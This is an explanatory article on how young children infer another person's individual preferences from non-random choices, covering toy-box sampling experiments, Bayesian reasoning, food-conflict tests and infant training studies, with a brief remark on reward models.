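# Inferring one person's preference from non-random choices: child studies, Bayesian models and learned rewards

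## What a choice can reveal about the person who makes it

Preference inference means working out what someone likes from what they do. Economists do it with purchases, and online shops do it with past orders. Children begin to do it with the people around them at about age two. Tastes are hard to infer because a choice also depends on what was on offer and on how appealing the options are to people in general.

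Developmental psychologists study this problem with boxes of toys. Suppose a woman looks into a box that holds mostly toy ducks and a few toy frogs, and takes out five frogs. An onlooker would probably conclude that she likes frogs. If the box held mostly frogs, the same choice would be much weaker evidence, even if she seemed just as pleased with the toys, because anyone who reached in without looking would probably take out mostly frogs. *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) found that preschoolers and 20-month-olds inferred a preference only when the toys a person took did not match the mix in the box. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, the adult in the toddlers' version played happily with the toys either way, so her enjoyment alone did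 not persuade them.

### Preferences and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Preferring something is different from liking it, because a preference is comparative. The woman might like frogs and like ducks even more. A preference is also subjective, meaning it belongs to someone, so it differs from the claim that frogs are better than ducks in some impersonal sense.

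Psychologists usually add that a preference lasts. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) propose that children assume preferences are stable over time and apply to kinds or features of things, not just to single objects. On their account, children also assume that preferences vary in strength and that a stronger preference makes the choice more likely.

A momentary goal need not last in this way. The woman may want five frogs because she is setting up a pond scene, or because a child across the room asked for them. Once she has them, the goal is gone, and tomorrow she may choose ducks. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Choosing five frogs in one sitting is therefore weaker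 evidence of a lasting preference than choosing a frog on each of five days.

One could try to avoid the problem by defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping mental states altogether, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Economists have largely not followed him, and the two boxes show one reason to hesitate. In both cases the woman took frogs when she could have taken ducks. If taking X when Y is available means preferring X, she prefers frogs in both cases and the contents of the box are irrelevant. An onlooker who treats the boxes differently has to think of a preference as something underlying the choices, which a given set of choices may or may not reflect.

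### Three explanations of five frogs

The boxes differ in the base rate of each kind of item, which is its share of the items a person could have chosen. If frogs make up 18% of the toys, their base rate is 18%. An onlooker could explain the five frogs in at least three ways.

The woman may have taken the toys at random, either because she wasn't looking or because she didn't care which ones she got. In that case, she was equally likely to take any toy in the box.

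Someone may choose toy frogs over toy ducks because the frogs are nicer. Perhaps the frogs squeak and the ducks do not, so almost anyone would pick them. This explanation relies on generic desirability, the degree to which people take a thing to be good or likeable for anyone. Children do sometimes treat another person's choice as evidence about the thing itself. In *If you don't want it, neither do I*, four-year-olds valued an option less after an adult who knew what it was had passed it over. When the adult had chosen a box without looking inside, the children chose at random.

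Another possibility is that this woman likes frogs. That would be an individual preference, a lasting liking for one kind of thing over another that other people need not share. In *Infants Generalize Preference Across Objects*, Liu and Sun (2018) contrast such preferences with conventional behaviour and cite a growing body of research in which infants tell the two apart.

These explanations can overlap. Frogs might be the better toy for most people, and this woman might also be unusually fond of them. Generic desirability and individual preference both imply that she will take a frog again if offered one frog and one duck, but only generic desirability implies that a stranger will too.

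Infants seem able to treat another person's attitude either as information about the object or as that person's own preference. In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, Egyed, Király and Gergely showed 18-month-olds an adult who expressed emotions towards objects. When the adult first addressed the infants with communicative signals, they took the display to be about the object and expected other people to share the attitude. Without those signals, they attributed the attitude to that adult alone. The woman's choices of frogs also fit a third reading, person-relative desirability, in which a thing is in fact good for one kind of person and not for another, regardless of anyone's point of view. Her choices would look the same if she simply had a subjective liking for frogs.

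### How surprising the five frogs are

Chance is the easiest of the explanations to test because it gives the result a definite probability. If each blind draw yields a frog with probability *p*, and the mix in the box hardly changes as toys come out, the probability of drawing five frogs in a row is *p*⁵. That is about 0.0002, or roughly 1 in 5,300, if 18% of the toys are frogs. It is about 0.03 at 50%, about 0.37 at 82%, and exactly 1 if the box holds only frogs.

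Each frog removed from a box makes the next one a little less likely to be drawn, so these probabilities are slightly too high. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, gives the number of toys in the preschoolers' box as 38. If seven of the 38 are frogs (about 18%), the probability of drawing five frogs in a row at random is about 0.00004, roughly a fifth of what the simple formula gives. The correction is minor for the 50% and 82% boxes, where the probabilities become 0.02 and 0.34, and the ranking of the boxes stays the same.

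Psychologists describe the result from the 18% box as a violation of random sampling, meaning that the choices are too unlike the base rates to be a plausible result of blind drawing. Inferring that she likes frogs takes more than a small probability. The figure 0.0002 is the probability of five frogs if she drew blind, and an onlooker needs Bayes' rule to get from that to the probability that she drew blind, given five frogs.

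### Bayes' rule

In words, the rule states that belief in a hypothesis after the evidence (the posterior) is proportional to belief in it beforehand (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where the vertical bar means "given". The denominator P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, explain the approach for developmental psychologists, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists theory of mind, the understanding of other people's mental states, among the many areas where researchers have applied it. The rule describes what a good reasoner would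 conclude. Nobody needs to suppose that a two-year-old does the multiplication.

Here is a crude example with invented priors. Before the woman reaches into the box, an onlooker assigns a probability of 0.5 to chance and 0.25 each to generic desirability and individual preference. Suppose also that a woman who favours frogs, for either reason, always takes a frog, so the likelihood of five frogs is 1 under both of those hypotheses. These assumptions give the following posteriors.

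| Frogs in the box | Probability of five frogs by blind drawing | Posterior: chance | Posterior: generic desirability | Posterior: individual preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 82% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the probabilities don't change. A woman who can only take frogs will take them whatever she likes, so an onlooker learns nothing about her preference. With the 18% box, the probability that she picked at random falls almost to zero, but this depends on the prior. If the onlooker had seen someone blindfold her and gave her only one chance in 10,000 of peeking, the probability that she picked at random would still be about 0.65 after she drew five frogs from that box.

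The last two columns are identical in every row, and no change to the box could make them differ. The five frogs are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the evidence doesn't change the onlooker's initial ratio between them. When frogs are rare, chance becomes a less probable explanation, and the alternatives gain the probability it loses in proportion to their priors. The columns would still be identical without the crude assumption that she always takes a frog, as long as her liking is equally strong under both hypotheses.

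When people watch one person take the rare toy and conclude that the taste is hers in particular, they must be relying on something other than the sample to decide that it is particular to her. They may be relying on prior expectations about what toy choices indicate. Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, in *When Choices Are Not Personal*, found that preschoolers took one demonstrator's selections to indicate only that demonstrator's own preference. Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Personal or Is It Social?*, asked 420 preschoolers in the United States and China what a new person would do after they had watched someone else act. The children were most likely to extend labels to the new person and least likely to extend preferences, with object functions and game rules in between. A child with expectations like these favours individual preference as the explanation before she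 sees any choices, and still favours it after watching someone pick five rare frogs.

Lucas and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable for a child who has seen only a few choices to start by assuming that everyone has the same preferences, or that a "preference" is just recognizing which options are good. That is the simpler theory, and a few observations seldom give enough reason to abandon it.

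### Evidence that could separate taste from general appeal

To get beyond the priors, an onlooker needs evidence that is more probable under one of the two hypotheses than the other, but the woman's own picks from the box are equally probable under both. Social psychologists reached a similar conclusion. In Harold Kelley's 1967 theory, as McArthur (1972) describes it, people explain a response by comparing it across conditions. These comparisons include distinctiveness (whether the response also occurs with other objects) and consensus (whether other people respond to the object in the same way). The ducks left in the box allow something like the first comparison, but watching one person choose provides no evidence of consensus.

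An onlooker's own taste is her most readily available evidence of what people generally like. Suppose that nine people in ten would prefer frogs to ducks if frogs were generically desirable, and that other people would split evenly if the woman just had an individual preference. If the onlooker prefers ducks, her taste has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, which favours individual preference by five to one. Combined with the priors in the table, this raises the posterior for individual preference to about 0.83 if the box was 18% frogs, but only to about 0.52 if it was 82% frogs, because chance is still a plausible explanation.

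Ma and Xu (2011), in *Young children's use of statistical sampling evidence to infer the subjectivity*, report that two-year-olds tended to take another person's non-random choices as a sign that the person's preference differed from their own. When the sampling was random, or the box held only one kind of item, they kept assuming the person shared their taste. The pattern was weaker at 16 months. A child's own taste is only one example of what people like, however, so a child with an unusual dislike of frogs would wrongly conclude that the person who takes frogs is the unusual one.

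Other people's choices are a better guide, since there can be many of them. On the same invented figures, when another person is offered a duck and a frog, choosing the duck favours individual preference by five to one, and choosing the frog favours generic desirability by 1.8 to one. It therefore takes about three people who agree with the woman to cancel one who does not. This assumes that they choose independently and know what they are choosing. If they are copying her, their agreement is much weaker evidence. The finding that four-year-olds marked down whatever an informed adult had passed over suggests that such influence starts early. Each person must also be offered both options, because taking a frog from a box containing only frogs shows nothing about taste.

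### Why the difference matters outside the nursery

Someone buying the woman a present doesn't need to know whether frogs appeal to everyone or just to her, because a frog is the right gift either way. The difference matters when the present is for her sister. Lucas and colleagues point out that economists and computer scientists face the same problem as the child when they infer what people value from what they choose. Recommendation systems, for instance, predict what one customer will like partly from other customers' choices, which works only as far as their tastes overlap. Anyone who learns values from behaviour can wrongly assume that everyone shares one person's taste, or wrongly treat the choice of a popular option as evidence of someone's character. Reward models, which are functions that developers fit to human choices or ratings in order to score an AI system's outputs, carry the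 same risk. A reward model fitted to pooled choices may reflect what most people find desirable and miss what a particular user wants.

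## Experiments in which someone takes toys from a mixed box

Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman ran two experiments with boxes like these. In the first, reported in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, 72 three- and four-year-olds met a puppet called Squirrel. He looked into a box, took out five toys of the same kind and played with them happily. A third of the children saw a box in which 18% of the toys were of that kind, a third saw a box with equal numbers of two kinds, and the rest saw a box with only that kind.

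Lucas and colleagues describe a version in which Squirrel took red discs and the mixed boxes also held blue plastic flowers. When he had finished, the experimenter set out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to choose the one Squirrel liked. Psychologists call the kind of toy he took (here the disc) the target, the kind he left (the flower) the alternative, and the kind that appears only at the test (the cylinder) the distractor. The experimenter then repeated the procedure with different toys, so each child could choose the target up to twice. A child who guessed both times would choose it 0.67 times on average.

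The children chose the target 1.67 times on average when targets made up 18% of the box, 1.29 times when they made up 50%, and 0.96 times when they made up 100%. With 24 children in each group, that comes to 40, 31 and 23 target choices out of 48.

### Simpler explanations

Squirrel behaved the same way in front of every child and only the contents of the box differed, so Kushnir and colleagues could rule out several cues that a child might use instead of base rates.

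Squirrel's apparent happiness can't explain the result, because he looked just as happy with the discs from the 100% box, and the children were much less inclined to say he liked those. The time he spent with the toys also can't explain which ones the children handed over, because he handled the target longest in all three groups.

The third cue is consistency. Someone who takes the same thing five times in a row seems to want it, and many infant studies treat repeated reaching for one object as the sign of a preference. Squirrel took five targets out of five whatever was in the box, so his consistency alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

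These comparisons show that a cheerful, consistent puppet is not enough. They don't show that cheerfulness is unnecessary, because Squirrel was cheerful every time.

A child could also produce part of this pattern without considering proportions. She might assume that anyone who takes one kind of toy and leaves another prefers the first. This rule predicts fewer target choices with the 100% box, where Squirrel had no other kind to leave, than with the mixed boxes. It predicts no difference between the 18% and 50% boxes, so the evidence in this experiment that children attend to proportions is the difference between those two boxes, 40 target choices versus 31.

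The experiment with toddlers is a better test of that rule, because both boxes held two kinds of toy. The children were about 20 months old, and the Association for Psychological Science gives their age range as 18 to 24 months. An adult replaced the puppet, and the children had less to remember. *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences* (Balakrishnan, 2012), which reused the design, reports that the toys were in a ratio of seven to 31. The adult took five toys of either the scarce or the common kind, and the toddlers inferred a preference only when she took the scarce kind. She passed over the other kind in both cases, so the toddlers can't have relied on that alone.

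The boxes also differed in other ways. Taking five of the seven rare toys left only two, while taking five of the 31 common toys left 26. A toddler might have noticed that the adult took most of the rare toys. Rare toys may also attract a child's attention, or seem special, no matter who takes them. Researchers could check by having a blindfolded person draw five rare toys from the same box. If children handed over the rare toy just as often, its rarity rather than anyone's preference would explain their choice.

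### When the person has no choice

Even with the 100% box, children chose the target somewhat more often than guessing would predict (0.96 times against 0.67). The difference was not statistically significant, and Lucas and colleagues accept that it may be due to chance. They also suggest why it might be real. Squirrel could have wandered off or played with something out of sight instead, so taking five discs suggests that he liked discs more than whatever else he might have done. If this explanation is right, children should stop favouring the target when they know that he has to take a toy.

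Familiarity could produce the same lean toward discs. After watching the 100% box, a child has just seen Squirrel play with discs but not with the flower or the cylinder. Making Squirrel choose would not remove that difference, so if the lean persisted, familiarity would be the better explanation.

The preference we can infer from a choice also depends on which part of the outcome the person controls. In *Can preschoolers use probability to infer others' desires?*, Doan, Friedman and Denison told 60 three-year-olds stories in which one character went to a gumball machine with mostly red gumballs and another went to a machine with mostly purple ones. Both got a red gumball. A buyer can choose the machine but not the gumball, so anyone who wants red should go where red is common. The better guess is therefore that the character at the mostly red machine wanted a red one. With the toy box, choosing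 a rare toy is stronger evidence of liking it, because Squirrel can see the toys and pick them one by one. A child who had learned only that "rare means liked" would pick the wrong character in the gumball stories.

### Delight, disgust and the experimenter's words

Balakrishnan, then an undergraduate at Berkeley, varied a puppet's emotional reaction as well as the base rates of the toys. Sixty-four children aged three to five watched the puppet take five toys of one kind from a clear jar. The toys were either the scarce kind or the common kind, and after each one the puppet exclaimed "yay!" or "yuck!". Sixteen children saw each of the four combinations.

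The children offered Andy the scarce toys more often than chance when he had been delighted with them, as Kushnir and colleagues would have predicted. But they also offered him the common toys more often than chance when he had been delighted with those. Balakrishnan suggests that the children gave extra weight to his strong display of pleasure. If so, the earlier result may hold when an adult plays contentedly but not when the adult cheers over every toy.

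After "yuck!", the children's choices were at chance with either jar. Andy kept deliberately picking out toys that disgusted him, which may have confused them, although one child pointed to the toy Andy had been taking and said "Certainly not that one!" In pilot tests, undergraduates made more sense of the same scene, and some seemed to think Andy was removing the rare toys because he disliked them.

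Balakrishnan reports a significant effect of the base rates (p = 0.01) and a weaker effect of emotion (p = 0.10). The test of base rates compared how often children offered the scarce toy, the common toy and the distractor after watching Andy take scarce toys and after watching him take common ones. A child who always offered whatever Andy had taken would offer the scarce toy in one case and the common toy in the other. That alone would produce a significant difference, even if she ignored the mix. Balakrishnan lists whether the children used the probabilities at all as a question for future work.

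The experimenter's wording can also influence children. In the toy-box task, asking what the puppet likes invites the child to think about liking when she might otherwise have thought about a game or a habit. According to the abstract of *Verbal framing and statistical patterns influence children's attributions to situational*, earlier studies found that children use both the wording and the statistical pattern of someone's behaviour to explain it by something about the person. In the preprint's own experiment, with 218 four- and six-year-olds, both changed how far children explained behaviour by the situation, but neither changed how far they explained it by the person. If the same holds for toy boxes, asking only which toy Squirrel likes would miss part of the box's effect, because a child who sees a box full of discs may become readier to say "he took discs because that's what was there"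 without becoming less ready to say that he likes them.

### Stronger and weaker preferences

A rule that infers a preference whenever choices look too unlikely to be chance can tell us only whether someone has a preference, not how strong it is. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015) asked whether children also infer the strength. Instead of a box, they used two toys on a table. A puppet called Duckie looked from one toy to the other, picked one up, held it for a second and put it back. He showed no pleasure and said nothing, so the children could judge only from his choices.

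Duckie chose toy A over toy C every time or nearly every time, and toy B over C less reliably. He never chose between A and B. The children then said which of those two he liked more. They also saw each of the three toys paired with a new toy, D, and gave him the one they thought he liked more from each pair.

| | Experiment 1 (31 children) | Experiment 2 (35 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Duckie chose A over C | 5 times out of 5 | 5 times out of 6 |
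| Duckie chose B over C | 7 times out of 10 | 7 times out of 11 |
| Children who chose A over B | 25 (81%) | 24 (69%) |
| Children who chose A over D | 24 (77%) | 25 (71%) |
| Children who chose B over D | 19 (61%) | 18 (51%) |
| Children who chose C over D | 12 (39%) | 13 (37%) |

Most of the children said that Duckie liked A more than B, even though he had picked up B seven times and A only five, so they can't have been going by how often he chose each toy. In the first experiment, they might have used a shortcut, treating a toy he always took as a favourite and lumping the others together. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues ran the second experiment, in which there was no toy that Duckie always took.

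The children also can't have needed to see choices too unlikely to be chance, because they ranked the toys after seeing choices that didn't depart much from random sampling. Someone who picked between two toys by tossing a coin would choose A at least five times out of six about 11% of the time, and B at least seven times out of 11 about 27% of the time.

Hu and colleagues report p < .01 in both experiments for the differences among the three comparisons with D, but their test statistics, 8.07 and 8.34 with two degrees of freedom, correspond to p-values of about .02. With so few children, the figures for toy C are also too close to half to show that the children thought Duckie would prefer a new toy.

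The answers of individual children are more persuasive. Some children gave Duckie the familiar toy in all three comparisons with D, and others gave the new toy in all three, so their rankings of A, B and C can't be inferred. Among the children whose answers put the toys in a consistent order, 16 followed Duckie's order and four reversed it in the first experiment. In the second, 14 followed it and two reversed it.

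Hu and colleagues could not tell whether children were tracking the proportion of times Duckie chose a toy or the number of times he turned it down. In the second experiment he turned down A once, B four times and C 12 times, so both measures rank the toys the same way. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a toy he chose 16 times out of 20 with one he chose three times out of five. He would have chosen the first toy a higher proportion of the time, but also turned it down four times rather than two.

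Younger children also respond to how consistently someone chooses. WashU's *Infants know what we like best, study finds* describes an experiment in which women asked infants for one of two toys, and the infants reached for the stuffed animal that the woman asking had consistently chosen before. Lori Markson, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that the team hoped to study next how the ratio of consistent to inconsistent choices matters to infants.

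### Repeating the toy-box task

The closest thing to a direct replication is a follow-up test by Diesendruck and colleagues. In their main study, the contents of the box did not affect preschoolers' answers about a single demonstrator in the way Kushnir and colleagues had found. The demonstrator had made the same selection twice, taking ten target toys in all, and the researchers suspected that the repetition had weakened this effect.

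Someone who draws blind from a box in which half the toys are targets has a probability of about 0.03 of taking five targets in a row, but only about 0.001 of taking ten. After ten targets, an onlooker therefore has good reason to infer a preference from the 50% box too. Repetition should make no difference with the 100% box, because every toy in it is a target.

Diesendruck and colleagues therefore tested another 50 three- and four-year-olds, who saw one demonstrator make the selection once. The table gives the average number of target choices out of two.

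| Targets in the box | Kushnir and colleagues (72 children) | Diesendruck and colleagues (50 children) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.67 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Expected from guessing | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The main result held up. Children who saw the 18% box chose the target more often than the other two groups combined, and only they did better than chance. The steady decline from 18% to 50% to 100% did not reappear, because the 50% group scored below the 100% group. That low score accounts for most of the difference between the 18% group and the other two combined. The gap between the 18% and 100% groups is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

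As before, the 100% group chose the target slightly more often than chance, but not significantly so. Two small groups with the same result are weak evidence, but they make it less safe to assume that children who see a uniform box answer at random.

The finding has nevertheless become a standard reference. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, for example, cites it as evidence that preschoolers infer preferences from departures from random sampling. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large preregistered replication of the toy-box task or a comparison of how children from different cultures do on it. The children in the graded-preference experiments were mostly white and middle class. Flanagan and colleagues compared American and Chinese preschoolers but did not test whether children use base rates to detect a preference.

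The small number of children makes the finer details hard to settle. Each preschooler answered only twice, so one lucky guess moves a child's score by half the scale. If scores varied about as much in the original experiment as in the follow-up, the gap between the original's 18% and 50% groups was roughly twice its standard error, which is borderline. The experiments give good reason to think young children treat the deliberate choice of a scarce toy as a sign of liking, but much weaker reason to think their confidence rises smoothly as the toy gets scarcer.

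The test question also can't show whether children thought that Squirrel in particular liked the chosen toys or that anyone would. Kushnir and colleagues asked only about Squirrel and did not ask what a second puppet would like.

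## Experiments that set an adult's taste against the child's own

A child who hands Squirrel a disc may think that he likes discs, or may think that discs are good toys. Experimenters can test which by having an adult like something that the child dislikes. Suppose a toddler loves crackers and dislikes broccoli. An adult tastes both, enjoys the broccoli and asks for more food. The toddler should offer a cracker if she thinks crackers are the better food for everyone, and broccoli if she thinks the liking is particular to the adult.

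A toddler might also offer broccoli because she wants to keep the crackers. Researchers therefore need a comparison in which the adult shares the child's taste. The table shows what a toddler who prefers crackers would offer in each case, depending on how she decides.

| How the toddler decides | Adult liked the crackers | Adult liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Offers what she likes herself | Crackers | Crackers |
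| Keeps what she likes and gives away the rest | Broccoli | Broccoli |
| Offers what the adult liked | Crackers | Broccoli |

Psychologists use "projection" to mean predicting another person's taste from one's own. A toddler who projects might believe that crackers are better for anyone. Or she might understand that wanting happens inside a person, but assume that everyone wants the same things. Either belief would lead her to offer crackers every time, so we can't tell from the test which one she holds.

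### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave this test to 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to try Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other for about ten seconds each. She said "Mmm!" and "Eww!" but avoided words like "yummy", which some children might not have known.

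She then held out her hand, palm up, midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Nothing about the request showed which food she wanted, so the children had to rely on how she had reacted earlier. About half of them had seen her enjoy the crackers, and the rest had seen her enjoy the broccoli.

Many of the children gave her nothing. The counts in the last two rows of the table follow from the percentages that Repacholi and Gopnik report and the number of children in their statistical tests.

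| | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 81 | 78 |
| Children who offered food | 26 (32%) | 55 (71%) |
| Offered crackers when the adult liked crackers | 13 of 18 (72%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |
| Offered broccoli when the adult liked broccoli | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The well-known figure of 12.5% is one child out of eight. Those eight were unusual, because 81% of the 14-month-olds who saw the adult enjoy broccoli gave her nothing, compared with 54% of those who saw her enjoy the crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of the children who gave nothing were troubled by an adult who seemed to want broccoli. On this view, they had noticed that her taste differed from theirs but didn't yet know how to interpret the difference.

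Some of the younger children may not have understood that the adult was asking for anything. In a warm-up game of give and take, only 44% of the 14-month-olds handed over a toy both times, compared with 72% of the 18-month-olds. Others may not have wanted to part with their food. Of the 26 younger children counted as offering food, nine held it out and then took it back.

The results for the 18-month-olds are firmer. When the adult had liked the broccoli, they offered it 18 times out of 26. That is only moderate evidence by itself, since children who picked a bowl at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The comparison with the other condition is more convincing, because they offered broccoli only seven times out of 29 when the adult had liked the crackers. Toddlers who were just keeping the crackers for themselves would have offered broccoli about equally often in both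 conditions.

Age also mattered within the older group. When Repacholi and Gopnik split it at the median age of 18.27 months, the younger half had offered broccoli to the broccoli-lover about seven times out of 14, and the older half about 11 times out of 12. A gradual change is at least as likely as a jump from guessing to near-perfect performance within weeks, because there were so few children and the researchers made the split after noticing a correlation with age.

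The toddlers may not have thought about desires, and may have just remembered which food went with the adult's smile and offered it to make her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children would then have done the same. That reply isn't decisive, because 18-month-olds may simply be better at remembering which food went with which face. Repacholi and Gopnik also point out that the children found the disgusted face intriguing and often laughed at it, so they had at least as much reason to try to see it again.

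Another possibility is that the toddlers thought the adult was only pretending to like broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik consider this unlikely because she really ate it, and even very young children don't try to eat pretend food. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) describes a more difficult objection, that a toddler could succeed by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children.

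### Repeating the test

A study with many more children also found that the younger ones fail. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, gave the conflict version to 84 infants aged 14 to 17 months before a training study. The food pairs included celery with rice puffs and cucumber with Cheerios. Of the 76 infants who offered something, 24 (32%) offered the food the adult had liked and 52 offered the food she had disliked.

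That is clearly below half, so infants of this age do lean towards their own favourite. It is also well above one in eight, which suggests the original figure exaggerated how uniformly they do so. The later study included no 18-month-olds, and it is not an independent replication because Gopnik took part in both.

The older children's success looks less secure. According to *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015), later studies by Wright and Poulin-Dubois in 2012 and by Chiarella and colleagues in 2013 found that toddlers' ability to set aside their own preference was fragile. Defenders of the original result can accept this, because Repacholi and Gopnik described 18 months as a transition point, and a new ability might well show up in one version of a task and not in another.

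Hobbs and Spelke's own experiments suggest a different reason why 14-month-olds fail. An adult repeatedly reached for one of two toys, a ball or a teddy bear. Later, when both toys were out of her reach and sight, she asked the child for help. The 24-month-olds used her earlier reaching to decide which toy to give her. The 14-month-olds willingly handed over a toy, but did not use her earlier reaching to choose it. They gave her the right toy only when she could see it and looked and reached towards it as she asked.

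The experimenters did not arrange for the adult to want the toy that the child liked less. The 14-month-olds may therefore have had difficulty using someone's earlier actions to work out what she is asking for now. If the same is true in the broccoli test, an infant who doesn't know which food the adult wants might offer her own favourite. Offering crackers would then not show that the infant believes everyone likes them.

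### Boring toys from a jar of interesting ones

Ma and Xu set an adult's taste against the child's by using base rates instead of smiles and disgusted faces. As Hobbs and Spelke describe it, an adult took six boring toys from a jar and later asked the child for a toy when a more interesting kind was also available. Children of about 22 months gave her a boring toy if the jar had held mostly interesting ones, but the interesting toy if it had held only boring ones.

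This is good evidence against the idea that toddlers just remember which toys went with which person. The adult took six boring toys from each jar, so a child who merely associated her with boring toys would have given her a boring one in both cases. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference* lists a further condition in which the adult sampled at random, and there too two-year-olds kept to their own taste.

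A child who finds the interesting toys more fun has reason to think other people will too. If she sees an adult take six boring toys from a jar of mostly interesting ones, she has to give up either the idea that the adult took toys at random or the idea that the adult shares her taste. If the jar holds only boring toys, she can keep both ideas.

The younger children in the study, about 16 months old, showed only a weaker form of this pattern. Ma and Xu concluded that the ability begins at around 16 months and develops over the months that follow. Hobbs and Spelke take the same results to mean that 16-month-olds don't reliably distinguish the two situations.

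Both readings can be true. If only some 16-month-olds take account of how an adult chose her toys, the difference between the two situations will be small and easy to miss in a group of toddlers.

In the toy-box experiments, Squirrel's discs and flowers were not chosen to be dull or exciting, so a child could say that Squirrel liked discs without going against her own opinion. The two-year-olds who offered a boring toy in Ma and Xu's study did something harder, because they gave more weight to someone's unlikely choices than to their own view of which toy was better.

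### Teaching infants that tastes differ

If children project their own tastes onto others because they haven't yet seen enough disagreement, showing them more of it should make the change happen earlier. Lucas and colleagues made this prediction from their simulation of the shift between 14 and 18 months, and Doan and colleagues tested it. In Doan and colleagues' first experiment, 55 infants took the food test, and the researchers trained 40 who had failed to offer the adult the food she liked.

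During the training, two adults took turns reacting to toys from a jar. For 20 of the infants, one adult was delighted by the toy dogs and disgusted by the trucks, and the other reacted the opposite way. For the other 20, both adults liked and disliked the same toys. Each infant also tasted another pair of foods and then saw an adult react to them. In the first group the adult rejected the infant's favourite, and in the second she liked it too. The researchers then repeated the food test with new foods straight after training and again the next day.

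| Infants who offered the food the adult liked | Adults disagreed | Adults agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Next day | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

On the second day, the infants who had seen adults disagree did much better. Doan and colleagues had not predicted that the benefit would take a day to appear. They suggest that the infants may have needed one more example, which the first day's test supplied, since the adult again liked what the infant disliked. Sleep might also have helped them consolidate what they had learned. The study does not show which explanation is right.

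The infants might instead have learned a simple rule, such as always giving the adult the food they themselves disliked. To check, Doan and colleagues gave the same training to another 20 infants but had the adult share the infant's taste on the second day. Only seven of them offered the food they disliked, compared with 15 of the 20 in the first experiment, so they had not just learned to give that food away. The other 13 gave the adult the food they both liked, a majority that could easily be chance. Across the two experiments, 28 of the 40 infants who saw adults disagree offered what the adult liked on the second day. Infants who were guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

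Even so, the evidence for an effect of training is weak. Doan and colleagues report p = .01 for the difference between the groups on the second day, but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about .025. The groups differed on only one of the two test days, and testing twice raised the probability of a false positive. Doan and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and said they were already running a replication.

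The infants who saw adults agree had all failed the initial test, and nothing in their training showed them that tastes differ. Yet seven of the 20 (35%) succeeded each time they took the test again, slightly more than the 27% of untrained infants who had succeeded on the initial test. Failing once therefore barely predicted whether an infant would fail again. Some of them may have improved with practice, but the simpler explanation is that a single offer of food is a very noisy measure. It can show that infants of one age do better than infants of another, but not which infants understand that tastes differ.

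### Choosing whose hidden toy to take

Knowing that tastes differ also helps a child who wants something for herself. Fawcett and Markson (2010), in *Children Reason About Shared Preferences*, studied 144 children aged about 23 or 28 months. Each child met two women and saw four pairs of toys. In each pair, one toy was colourful and did something interesting (for example, a baton with rattling beads) and the other was plain (for example, a black plastic pipe). One woman liked all the fun toys and disliked the plain ones, and the other had the opposite taste. Each child played with both toys in each pair, which showed the researchers which kind she preferred. All but five children preferred the fun ones.

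Each woman then brought out a small opaque bag and said that her favourite toy from home was inside. The children could take only one bag, and 79% chose the one from the woman who shared their taste. When the women offered their favourite books instead, 73% did the same.

The children might have followed this woman simply because they liked her better, but results from two other groups make that unlikely. One group chose between toys that neither woman had seen, and the other between toys that both women said they disliked. Neither group reliably favoured the woman who shared their taste, so the children followed her only when she was recommending something.

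In a second experiment with 24 children, the women disagreed about either food or television programmes. The children then chose between the women's favourites in both categories. In the category where they had seen the women disagree, 21 of the 24 (88%) picked the favourite of the woman who shared their taste. In the other category, only 13 (54%) did. Two-year-olds apparently don't assume that someone who agrees with them about cartoons will also agree about snacks. Forgetting who liked what probably doesn't explain the lower figure. The choice in the other category always came last, but so did the books in the first experiment, and the children remembered well enough then.

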